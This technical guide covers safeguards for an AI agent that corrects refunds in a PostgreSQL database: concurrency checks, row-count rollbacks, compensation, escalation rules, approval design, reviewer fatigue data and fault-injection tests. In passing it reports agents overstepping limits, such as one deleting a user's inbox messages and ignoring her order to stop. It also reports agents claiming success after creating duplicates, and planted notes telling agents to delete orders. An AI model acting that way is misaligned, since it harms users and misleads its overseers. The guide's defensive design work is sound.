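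Snapshot isolation also permits write skew, in which two transactions each follow a rule on their own but together break it. Suppose the agent and an employee both check return 4821907 at the same moment, find no correction, and each add one. They write different rows, so both transactions commit and the customer pays twice. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent finds no uses of a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a use of it. The edits are in different files and merge without a conflict, but they break the program.

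PostgreSQL's strictest setting, Serializable, would cancel one of the two refund transactions if both used it. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) similarly concludes that a snapshot is enough for AI workflows that only read fixed resources, but that those that also write need a stronger guarantee.

### Checking again at the moment of the write

PostgreSQL has no record of what the model read earlier, so the write has to include that information. One way is to include the number from a version column, which goes up with every change to the row.

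| Time | Agent | Employee | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | Reads refund 7730412 | | 3 |
| 10:14:20 | The model is still working | Puts the refund on hold because the customer disputes it | 4 |
| 10:14:45 | Tries to mark version 3 as a duplicate | | 4 |

```sql
UPDATE refunds SET status = 'duplicate', version = version + 1
WHERE refund_id = 7730412 AND version = 3;
```

The update matches no row, so the hold stays in place. The tool reads the row again and gives the model the new values. A trigger, code that the database runs on every change, should increase the version number, because the version column is useless if one program changes a row without increasing the number.

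Version checks also block writes after harmless changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has read a data snapshot as validated and ready for release. A routine audit entry and a failed validation both raise the version, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. The paper compares version checks with predicate checks, which test the facts that matter at the moment of the write. For a refund correction, those facts are that the return still has two payments and no adjustment, so fixing a typo in a customer note would not block the correction. But somebody has to list the right facts. If the list leaves out holds, the agent will charge a customer whose refund is in dispute.

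A version check can also miss rows that didn't exist when the agent read the table. If the retailer pays a 1,241st refund twice at 10:20, none of the 1,240 rows on the agent's list has changed, but the total is wrong. Zhang therefore proposes marking saved answers as fresh only if the system can establish that they are, and otherwise as possibly stale or undecidable.

The recheck that the retailer's tool already makes inside the write transaction can serve as the predicate check. It shortens the gap from minutes to milliseconds but doesn't close it. The usual way to close it is to lock the rows with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, but `refund_agent` doesn't have the UPDATE permission this requires, and nobody can lock an adjustment that doesn't exist yet. If the retailer allows only one adjustment per return, a unique constraint on `return_id` solves both problems, because PostgreSQL will reject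 a second adjustment, whoever adds it. The operation IDs described earlier block only the agent's own repeats, not an employee's correction of the same return.

Another constraint can reject any adjustment above the retailer's maximum of 500 euros, which would catch many of the errors caused by a switch to cents. *When AI Agents Commit* proposes that the check at commit also cover the policy and authority the agent relied on, in case, for example, finance withdraws its approval during the run.

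### An update that matches 38,600 rows

Finance has reviewed the list and wants the extra payment in each pair marked as a duplicate. It puts the 1,240 refund numbers in a table called `duplicates`, in a column named `id`. The harness connects with another account, which can change only the `status` column of `refunds`, and the agent writes this:

```sql
UPDATE refunds SET status = 'duplicate'
WHERE paid_at >= '2026-03-01' AND paid_at < '2026-04-01'
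  AND refund_id IN (SELECT refund_id FROM duplicates);
```

The table `duplicates` has no column named `refund_id`, but PostgreSQL raises no error because SQL lets an inner query use columns from the outer one. PostgreSQL takes `refund_id` from `refunds` and compares each refund's number with itself. The condition is true for every row, so the statement matches all 38,600 refunds paid in March.

As with the adjustments, the tool checks the row count before it commits, and here it expects 1,240. PostgreSQL replies `UPDATE 38600`, so the tool rolls back before any other session can see the change, and returns this message:

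```text
ROLLED BACK: the UPDATE matched 38600 rows. Expected: 1240.
No refund has changed.
Check the WHERE clause. You cannot change the expected number.
```

Without the last line, a model could send the same statement again with 38,600 as the expected number. The expected number must also come from somewhere other than the statement it checks. If the agent had counted the rows with the same faulty condition, it would have expected 38,600 and the check would have passed. Here the harness counts the rows in finance's table.

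Requiring an exact count will sometimes block a good statement, for example after an employee has deleted one of the duplicate rows. This is a minor drawback for payments, but the retailer could accept a range of counts for a table that changes every second.

A correct count doesn't prove that the statement changed the correct rows. The tool can add `RETURNING refund_id` to the update so that PostgreSQL returns the ID of each row it changed, then compare those IDs with finance's list before committing. However, the 38,600 rows stay locked until the transaction ends, and a rollback can't recall a request that a trigger has already sent to another system.

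### Undoing steps that have already finished

A rollback works only before the commit and inside one database. After that, the retailer needs compensation, a new action that cancels the effect of a completed one. Databases have used this approach since the 1980s under the name saga, and *SagaLLM* (2025) applies it to agents by pairing each operation with a compensating one. For a wrong refund correction, the pairs could be:

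| Completed step | Compensation | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Added a row to `adjustments` | Delete the row | Reports that already include it |
| Charged the customer 149.90 euros | Pay the money back | Several days without the money, and any bank fees |
| Emailed the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

The tool runs compensating actions in the reverse order of the original writes. Each action has to check the current data first, because restoring an old value could erase a change made since. Compensation can also fail or time out, so it needs an operation ID like any other write. Zhang warns that a rollback is incomplete if it restores the database but not the files, caches and services the agent touched.

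The email should therefore go out last. The tool can write the email's text to an outbox table in the same transaction as the adjustment, and another program sends it once the charge has succeeded. If the transaction rolls back, the outbox entry is removed too, so no email is sent.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) aborted tasks in five different ways. The tasks included 500 emails, none of which should have gone out. With compensation alone, 400 were sent anyway. When the system held each email until its task committed, none were sent, and all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks were still delivered. Holding works only if the developer has labelled the email tool as irreversible. With the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out.

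### Transaction systems built for agents

Locking everything an agent reads, or restarting its task after a conflict, works poorly with slow models. Lyu and colleagues ran agents at the same time on ten sets of tasks with shared data. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was barely faster than running the agents one after another. Restarting after a conflict was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Their system, CoAgent, tells an agent which of its data has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its accuracy was within 5% of that method's.

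Other systems extend transactions to the agent's whole task. Atomix, built by Mohammadi and colleagues, records what a task reads and changes, and commits only when no earlier task can still affect the same data. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies changes to a shadow copy and checks the complete task before making the changes real. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats each round of exploring, executing and checking as a small transaction, and discards the rounds that fail. Mraz and colleagues propose recording each task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes, including what enters the agent's context.

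| System | What happens to a change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Database writes run at once, with compensation if the task aborts. Emails wait for the commit. | 30 simulated retail service tasks, with faults in 30% of tool calls | 57% finished cleanly, against 53% for replay from checkpoints and 0% to 7% for six other methods |
| Cordon | File changes go to a shadow copy. Outside actions wait in an outbox. | 45 workflows that each lead to a harmful action | Stopped all 45 in time, against 14 for existing types of defence |
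| Agentic Transaction | A step's changes survive only if it passes a confidence check. | 104 data analysis tasks | Scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model |
| State footprints | The program that assigns tasks puts conflicting ones in order. | Four coding tasks | On one task, a plan with the missing dependencies added succeeded and ran 1.23 times as fast as a sequential one |

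The results in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The most useful result for the retailer is a smaller one from Atomix, in a test with four agents, shared orders and a 10% fault rate. In that test, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 82% for checking for stale data at commit and retrying. The difference wasn't statistically significant. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed Atomix's rule that aborts a task after a stale read, the share of clean runs fell to 65%. Much of the benefit in that test therefore came from a check that an ordinary database tool can also make.

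Chen and colleagues designed their 45 workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon targets, so Cordon's perfect score is less surprising. In one type of case, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed, and Cordon discarded the deletions. An expected row count applies the same idea. In a separate test without a model, Cordon undid failed steps in about 4 milliseconds and passed the follow-up check in all 15 trials. Git's reset command left a median of 73 differences and never passed the check, because it restores only files that Git tracks.

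In Sun and colleagues' tests of file analysis, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps stayed in the workspace and the agent's memory. The tests didn't cover database writes, but this result applies to them too, so a harness that rolls back a write should also mark the results of that attempt as invalid in the context window. The overall gain depended on the model. With GLM-5.2 it was only 3.2 points, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

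Mraz and colleagues have not built the full system they propose, and their coding test mainly shows why it might be needed. On one task, running subtasks in parallel on the original plan took about 40% less time but produced incorrect results, because the plan left out some of the data the subtasks shared.

### What the systems treat as reversible

The systems differ most in how they treat writes to a live database. Atomix classes them as reversible, although other programs can read and act on a write before Atomix compensates for it. Cordon offers rollback only for changes in its shadow copy, and changes already released need compensation or manual review. According to Mraz and colleagues, the agent can cancel a change if the outside system can hold it as tentative. Otherwise, the agent can only compensate for it.

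PostgreSQL hides uncommitted changes from other sessions and can run on a branch. Lyu and colleagues' stronger claim, that agents often can't copy or buffer live systems at all, including production databases, is therefore too pessimistic for PostgreSQL, though it holds for a task that would have to keep a transaction open for minutes. The retailer can count on rollback within one tool call but has to plan for compensating actions after the call ends.

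Researchers disagree in a similar way about how to recover the agent itself. Sun and colleagues remove failed steps from its memory and try again. Mraz and colleagues point out that nobody can recreate a lost context exactly, because the model would generate different text the second time. They suggest giving a new agent the record of what has already changed and letting it repair the rest, but leave open when repair is better than rollback. For payments, rollback is the safer default, because a repair depends on the model correctly judging which steps are still valid.

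### When two records contradict each other

None of these methods helps if the stored data is contradictory. Suppose `refunds` lists two payments of 149.90 euros for return 4821907, but the payment provider's statement lists only one. The agent may take money from a customer who was paid only once if it trusts `refunds`, or leave a double payment uncorrected if it trusts the statement.

Models can't be relied on to mention such a conflict. Zhang cites research in which models answering questions from defective tables rarely flagged the defect. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) offers a good standard for agents. It plants 73 conflicting figures in the documents for 11 company reviews, and a report passes only if it points out the discrepancy, says that it needs resolving and compares the figures accurately. *KC-Bench* (2026) applies a similar rule to actions. Its retail agents must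 confirm that a customer's email address, name and postcode agree before disclosing or changing anything.

The retailer's harness handles a conflict in four steps:

1. It blocks writes for the return in question. Other returns can continue, unless the conflict suggests that a whole source is wrong, such as a statement with an entire day missing.
2. It saves both records outside the agent's control, with the source and the time of each reading. A later reading may return different values, and whoever investigates will need the originals.
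3. It tests whether lag explains the difference. It reads `refunds` again on the main server and waits for the provider's next daily statement.
4. If the records now agree, the agent starts its check of that return again with the new values. If they still differ, it reports both and changes neither.

The third step needs care because the two systems have no common snapshot. If a payment arrives between the two readings, the records will seem to conflict even though both are correct. To check for this, the harness can read `refunds`, then the provider's record, then `refunds` again. If the version number is the same both times, the difference was not caused by a change to `refunds` during the readings, though the provider's record may still be late.

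An agent can't safely assume that the newer record is correct. Zhang distinguishes an update, where the world has changed, from a revision, where an earlier record was wrong. The second row in `refunds` might describe a real payment that the provider hasn't reported yet, or it might be a duplicate of the first row created by an import error, and the agent can't tell which from a timestamp.

Some systems let the agent resolve conflicts. In *SLIDERS* (2026), an agent merges duplicate entries and settles contradictory values with SQL, using a record of where each value came from. This suits its purpose of collecting evidence from research papers, because the papers remain available if the agent chooses wrongly. A wrong choice about a refund takes money from someone's account, whereas waiting a day for a correction does the retailer little harm.

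The report for return 4821907 could look like this:

```text
CONFLICT: return 4821907. No correction written.
refunds, main server, 2 April 10:31:12: two payments of 149.90 euros
Provider statement, read 2 April 10:31:15: one payment of 149.90 euros
Read again on 3 April after the new statement: no change.
To resolve: did the customer receive one payment or two?
```

If finance had asked only for the number of double payments, the agent could still have answered by reporting 1,239 confirmed cases and one in dispute, rather than a total of 1,240.

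## Deciding when to escalate to a human

The conflict report on return 4821907 helps only if it reaches someone who can settle the question and has time to read it. People will stop reading such messages closely if the agent sends fifty a day, but if it sends none, it will have to guess. The retailer therefore has to decide which situations justify interrupting someone.

### Questions, approvals and escalations

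An agent can ask the user what a request means, usually before it writes anything. The harness can hold a finished statement until a person approves it. After a failure or a conflict, the agent can escalate, which means it stops and passes the decision and the evidence to a human operator.

Who the agent should contact may depend on the problem. Only the employee who made the request knows whether a refund "paid twice in March" includes one whose first payment went out in February. Approval should come from someone with authority over the money, preferably a different employee, because the requester might approve something based on their own misunderstanding. If the database keeps refusing connections, the agent has to contact an administrator.

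| Trigger | Example at the retailer | Response | Can the harness detect it without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request with several meanings | One of the two payments went out in February | Ask the user | No, though it can compare the results |
| A term that matches nothing in the database | "Premium customers", with no such column | Ask the user | Only partly, through errors and empty results |
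| An irreversible statement | DROP, TRUNCATE, or an adjustment that leads to a charge | Get approval | Yes, from the parsed statement and a list of tables |
| A write above a set limit | More than 100 rows or 5,000 euros | Get approval | Yes, by running it in a transaction and rolling back |
| An unexpected row count | 38,600 refunds instead of 1,240 | Roll back, then escalate if the next attempt also fails | Yes |
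| Permission denied | The task needs a table that the account can't read | Escalate | Yes, from the error code |
| An exhausted retry budget | The run needs a seventh retry | Escalate | Yes, from a counter |
| An unverifiable write | No confirmation as the time of collection approaches | Escalate | Yes, from its own log |
| Contradictory records | `refunds` and the provider's statement disagree | Escalate | Yes, if someone has programmed the comparison |
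| Suspicious instructions in the data | A support note tells agents to delete orders | Escalate | Not reliably |

The harness can detect most of these triggers with ordinary code. But as Zhang points out, nothing inside a data system can confirm that a query matches what the user needed.

The model should be able to escalate on its own initiative but not cancel an escalation that the harness has triggered. Telling the model to ask first is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

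### Risk classes assigned by a model

Some systems let the model decide which actions need a person's approval. In AskDB, built by Phan and colleagues, the model classifies every request as high-risk or low-risk. A request is high-risk if it would change data, reads a table that may be large or contain sensitive information, or is a vague administrative instruction such as "clean up old logs". For high-risk requests, the agent must present a plan, warn about the consequences and wait for the user to type "yes" or "proceed". DROP and TRUNCATE require a second confirmation. Low-risk requests don't need this confirmation.

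The tests of AskDB provide almost no evidence that these classes work. Phan and colleagues measured how accurately the agent answered questions from parts of Spider, a standard set of database questions. Whenever the agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user replied with a standard approval such as "yes, proceed", so it never rejected a plan. They report no figures for how often the model chose the wrong class or for the administrative tasks their summary mentions.

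Yan measured a classifier of this type, in which Claude Sonnet 5 read tool descriptions and labelled what each tool could do, such as spend money or delete something. Yan then simulated rules that each banned one type of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the classifier had assigned high confidence to many of its wrong labels. The tools included deliberately difficult ones, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower.

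The retailer doesn't need a classifier for most SQL, since a parser can distinguish an INSERT from a SELECT. But it should copy the fallback in Yan's system, which sends an action to a person instead of running it if the classifier fails, returns invalid output or finds no matching rule.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Only the model can detect that a request is vague, and tests show that models often miss this or don't ask for clarification. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 600 tasks with missing information, including tasks that change data. Models could ask a simulated user a limited number of questions. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in a fixed conversation format and 17.00% when it could choose its own steps. To test whether the questions or the SQL were at fault, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifying conversations of two models that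 had done better in the fixed format. Its success rate rose significantly, so poor questions were at least part of the problem.

Newer models do better but still leave questions unasked. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks that it could solve when given every clarification, drawn from a companion set of 300 with simpler databases. It got 22.8% right without asking and 74.3% when it could ask, but it raised only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average task. In 40.4% of tasks, it got the right answer with at least one ambiguity unresolved, which means it had made an assumption that happened to be right. An agent that does this with the March refunds could make the same assumption in April and be wrong.

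Forcing the agent to ask more questions raised its accuracy, from 64.9% when it was told to ask two to 88.9% when it was told to ask ten. But about half of the questions in the ten-question version concerned unimportant details or things the user couldn't answer.

Li and colleagues also told the agent to list its questions before asking any. It planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers or another look at the database, it often wrote the SQL without asking the rest. Giving the agent all the information about the database at the start didn't help either. It asked fewer questions and its accuracy fell to 69.6%.

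One remedy is to store the agent's list of open questions outside the model. The agent can ask, add or explicitly drop a question, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty.

| Method | Correct answers | Ambiguities raised | Wrong answers with an ambiguity unresolved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely | 74.3% | 73.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| Prompt asks for a list | 79.5% | 80.8% | 10.5% | 3.3 |
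| List stored outside the model | 81.3% | 87.5% | 8.2% | 4.2 |

On a second set of 225 tasks, the stored list again led the agent to raise more ambiguities, but accuracy was 67.1%, the same as for the agent that decided freely. The list therefore does more to prevent hidden assumptions than to improve accuracy. In a system that moves money, preventing those assumptions is still worth an extra question or two. The retailer's harness can store such a list and reject every write until the list is empty.

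An agent can also lose answers after the user gives them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, had 15 models question a simulated customer who wanted a system for turning questions into SQL. On average, the models correctly recorded 60% of the hidden requirements, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, recorded 81.7%. The models left 874 of the 4,122 facts that the customer disclosed out of the final document. These numbers are approximate because a model graded the results, and its verdicts on recorded requirements matched a human check only 70.6% of the time. The harness can reduce such losses by saving each answer and repeating it in the request for approval.

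An agent that handles a vague request correctly once may fail when given the same request again. Lee and colleagues ran each of their 366 hospital tasks five times. When the simulated user added details step by step, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded at least once in 96.5% of tasks but all five times in 57.7%. When the user changed the goal partway through, the figures were 66.2% and 7.5%. Current models are stronger, but an operator should still repeat every trial several times.

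Good questions are specific and easy to answer. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a system that finds ambiguous phrases and turns them into multiple-choice questions, with options taken from the database where possible. For example, a user who asks for the largest city could mean the largest by area or by population.

Zhang suggests asking a human when plausible interpretations would produce different results. The refund agent can run both versions of its query. Suppose it finds 1,240 returns with both payments in March, and 23 more with the first payment in February and the second in March. It then asks whether to include those 23. If both versions find the same returns, it doesn't need to ask. The harness should check this by comparing the return numbers, not just the totals.

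### A rule for when a review is worth its cost

For approvals and escalations, a simple rule compares the loss that a review would prevent with the cost of the review:

```text
escalate if  p × L × r > c
```

An agent should escalate an action to a human when p × L × r > c, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of such errors that a reviewer would catch, and c is the cost of one review. Suppose the chance of error is 2%, a mistake would cost 5,000 euros, a reviewer would catch 70% of mistakes, and a review costs 8 euros of someone's time. The review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.7 = 70 euros, so the agent should escalate. If a mistake would cost only 50 euros, the review prevents an average loss of 0.70 euros, which is less than it costs, so the agent shouldn't escalate. With the other numbers unchanged, a review breaks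 even when a mistake would cost about 571 euros.

The loss has to include everything that one mistake could affect. If a typical double payment is 50 euros, no single correction would justify a review. But one faulty condition in the query could make all 1,240 corrections wrong, a loss of 62,000 euros. Reviewing the whole batch would prevent an average loss of 868 euros.

The rule's weak point is that the chance of error is hard to estimate. The retailer can count past mistakes, but only those that somebody noticed. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute, since a model can be confident and wrong, as Yan's classifier was. An average error rate can also be misleading. Zhang points out that a statistical guarantee covers a whole population of requests, not any particular output. A 2% average might combine routine corrections that almost never fail with vague requests that fail a third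 of the time, so the retailer should estimate the rate separately for each type of action.

It also takes many trials to show that an error rate is low. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Under the rule, a possible loss of 5,000 euros warrants a review whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.23%. The retailer would need about 1,300 trials without a mistake to show that the agent's error rate was below that threshold.

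This threshold is often easier to calculate than the chance of error. Few people would trust an agent to be wrong less than 0.23% of the time, so the retailer should review the 5,000-euro action. For the 50-euro action the threshold is 23%, and an agent that failed that often would not be in use, so the action can run without review. Only cases between these extremes need a careful estimate of the chance of error.

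### How well people review

The 70% catch rate in this example is also a guess, and the measured rates are lower. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The share who rejected it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

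An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have helped very little. However, Anthropic makes the product and has an interest in showing users fewer prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have paid more attention.

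Reviewers did much better in Yan's study of 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. When a model approved the routine actions and sent people the rest, they blocked 53.9%. A third group set their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved the actions they were asked about.

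The difference between the two studies may come from the prompts. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. Reviewing an agent's actions on a production database is closer to what Anthropic's testers did. Even in Yan's study, about 35% of the people asked to approve each action let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet without anyone having requested it.

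People may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. This fits habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

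Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, could also explain part of the change. But the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

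These catch rates can change the result of the rule. The table uses a 2% chance of error and a review cost of 8 euros.

| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Average loss prevented, 5,000 euros at stake | Average loss prevented, 50 euros at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumption | 70.00 euros | 0.70 euros |
| 59.6% | Yan, approval of every action | 59.60 euros | 0.60 euros |
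| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 13.60 euros | 0.14 euros |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5.00 euros | 0.05 euros |

With a tired reviewer, the review isn't worth 8 euros even for the larger loss. Running the action without a review is still unsafe, because the average loss remains 100 euros. The retailer would need a better safeguard, such as an automatic check or a reviewer who sees fewer requests.

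### Approving every write or only a few

Requiring approval for every write is simple to enforce and avoids errors in classifying which writes are risky. Requiring approval for everything also led to the highest blocking rate in Yan's study, slightly above that of the model-filtered version. This is a sensible way to start with a new agent because the reviews help the retailer estimate how often the agent is wrong.

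When an agent constantly asks for approval, people find ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions had been approved automatically, and the paper attributes such settings to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce.

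Fewer approval prompts may therefore lead to less harm. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic classifier. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

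The retailer can avoid most of this conflict by grouping its writes. Approving 1,240 corrections one at a time would cost 9,920 euros at 8 euros each, and the reviewer would probably stop reading long before the end. Approving the whole batch at once costs far less and gives the reviewer a single decision to think about. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this approach. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but 3% of individual permission requests, although rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wanted something different.

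The retailer requires approval for every batch that leads to a charge. A small write that is easy to reverse, such as adding an internal note to an order, runs without approval but goes into the log. If one person receives more than about ten requests a day, the retailer reviews the limits. Ten is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the best value for database work.

### What the reviewer needs to see

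A person can approve a command without understanding its effect, as Alexey Grigorev did with `terraform destroy`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports of uninformative approval prompts. A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

The retailer's message therefore starts with the effect. The harness has saved the proposed corrections in a table called `correction_batch`, which the agent can't change.

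```text
APPROVAL NEEDED by 3 April, 16:00. No answer means no change.

Request from finance, 2 April: correct the March refunds paid twice.
Finance confirmed: only returns with both payments in March.

The change adds 1,239 rows to the `adjustments` table in the production database. On 4 April at 06:00, the payment system will take a total of 112,630.40 euros from 1,187 customers. The largest amount is 489.00 euros.

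STATEMENT
WITH op AS (
  INSERT INTO agent_operations (operation_id, return_id, amount)
  SELECT 'double-refund-2026-03/' || return_id, return_id, amount
  FROM correction_batch WHERE batch_id = 17
  ON CONFLICT (operation_id) DO NOTHING
  RETURNING return_id, amount
)
INSERT INTO adjustments (return_id, amount)
SELECT return_id, amount FROM op;

AFFECTED ROWS (3 chosen at random, full list in batch-17.csv)
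Return 4809113: paid 2 March and 4 March, correction 59.90 euros
Return 4833250: paid 11 March and 11 March, correction 120.00 euros
Return 4871092: paid 19 March and 23 March, correction 34.50 euros

EVIDENCE (read 3 April, 11:20)
refunds, main server: two payments for each return
Provider's statement: the same two payments
adjustments: no earlier correction for these returns
Not checked: whether an employee paid a customer twice on purpose
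Left out: return 4821907, because the records disagree

OPTIONS
A. Approve all 1,239 corrections
B. Remove some returns and request a new batch
C. Reject the batch

TO UNDO
Before 4 April, 06:00: finance deletes the rows of batch 17.
After that: the retailer has to pay the money back to each customer.
```

The harness fills in the numbers in the escalation message from the database and its own log. The model can add an explanation, but it shouldn't write the evidence, since the agents in Li's LIMBO tests usually reported success even after they had created duplicates. The message doesn't recommend an option, because the reviewer might accept a recommendation without checking it. It also lists what nobody has verified, so the reviewer knows where to look.

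Three random rows are enough for a reviewer to spot a mistake that affects every correction. If a mistake affects only 1% of the rows, there is about a 97% chance that none of the three contains it, so the reviewer also needs the full list. Sorting the list by amount or customer is a quick way to find unusual cases.

When the agent escalates after a failure, it uses the same format but reports the error instead of the effect. If the agent lacks permission to read a table, for example, it names the table, explains which part of the task depends on it, and lets the human choose between granting access and having the agent finish without it.

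### When nobody answers

The agent's run lasts ten minutes at most, but a person may take hours to reply. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median wait between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in the reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work. The harness must therefore be able to store a request and act on it after the run has ended.

The agent first closes any open transaction, so that no locks remain while it waits for the human's answer. It then saves the exact statement, the list of rows, the time of each reading and the deadline. It can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or finish its report and mark the batch as waiting.

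The harness sends a reminder to a second person halfway to the deadline. If nobody has replied by 16:00, the request expires and counts as a refusal. The retailer chose that time to give finance the last two hours of the working day to check the new rows and delete any mistakes before the money moves. A later approval has no effect, and the harness offers to prepare a new request from current data.

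An approval that arrives in time may still be out of date. Suppose an employee corrects two of the returns by hand, and two hours later, at 15:40, someone approves the batch. When the tool opens a new transaction and repeats its checks, it finds only 1,237 returns that still need a correction, so it rolls the transaction back. The harness then sends a new request that lists the two differences. The approval covers only the saved statement and rows, so the agent can't use it for another batch.

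Approvals must come through a channel that the agent can't write to. Otherwise, the agent could mistake a support note containing the words "approved by finance" for a real approval.

Refusal is the right default for the refund task because a one-day delay does little harm. In a few cases, though, doing nothing is riskier. Suppose the agent discovers at 05:00 that some adjustments already in the table are wrong, and the payment system will collect the money at 06:00. The retailer should decide in advance on a safe, easily reversed action for such cases. In this one, the harness pauses the collection until somebody answers.

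## Testing the safeguards before and during use

A safeguard can be missing without causing any error. The `ALTER ROLE` commands that set the agent's time limits affect only sessions that start afterwards. If the database tool reuses older connections and doesn't reset the limits itself, the agent's queries still have no time limit, and nobody will notice until one runs for hours. Before giving the agent access to live data, the retailer therefore causes each failure on purpose on a test copy with no connection to the payment system.

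### An acceptance test

Causing a failure deliberately to see how a system responds is called fault injection. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends writing down in advance what should happen in each test, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. These are the retailer's tests:

| Injected fault | Expected behaviour | Evidence of a pass |
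|---|---|---|
| A query that never ends in practice: `SELECT pg_sleep(3600)` | PostgreSQL cancels it after 25 s, and the tool returns the error within 30 s | Code 57014 in the server log, and no query still running under the agent's account |
| A result far over the cap: `SELECT * FROM refunds` | The model receives at most 200 rows and 8,000 characters, with a notice | 201 fetched rows in the tool's log, and the notice in the text that the model received |
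| A lost reply: a proxy closes the connection after the commit | The tool repeats the write with the same operation ID and reports that the correction exists | Two attempts in the server log, but one row in `agent_operations` and one in `adjustments` |
| A lagging replica: the tester stops it from applying changes | The tool reads the main server or reports that the replica is out of date | One correction for the return, and the log position of each reading |
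| A refused permission: no SELECT on `refunds` | The agent stops trying to read the table and escalates | Code 42501 in the server log, no login attempt under another name, and a request in the operator's queue |
| An absent operator | The harness sends a reminder, then the request expires, and a late approval has no effect | An expired request, no new rows in `adjustments`, and no open transaction during the wait |
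| A restore from backup: the tester deletes 1,000 refunds at a known time | An administrator recovers them on a second server and copies them back | All 1,000 rows match a saved list, later orders are still there, and recovery met its time limit |

The first test uses `pg_sleep` because the tool's plan check would reject the join with the missing condition before it ran. The result cap also needs tests with exactly 200 and 201 short rows, since an off-by-one error would produce a wrong notice at those sizes.

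A frozen server is also worth testing, because it keeps its connections open but never answers. A tool that handles only connection errors would wait indefinitely. The tests in *No Decision Without a Record* included stopping, killing, freezing and slowing PostgreSQL. Each fault began 20 seconds into a 75-second run and lasted 20 seconds, which left 35 seconds to see whether the system recovered.

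A script can run most of these tests without a model by sending fixed statements through the tool to check the settings and the code. The retailer then repeats the tests with the live agent to see what the model does after a refusal, or when nobody answers.

Each live test needs a comparison run without the fault, because the agent might have failed the task anyway. Mazumder and Lia record the tool's replies in a clean run, then replay them with one reply changed. After the developer makes a fix, they inject the same fault again to check whether the failure is gone.

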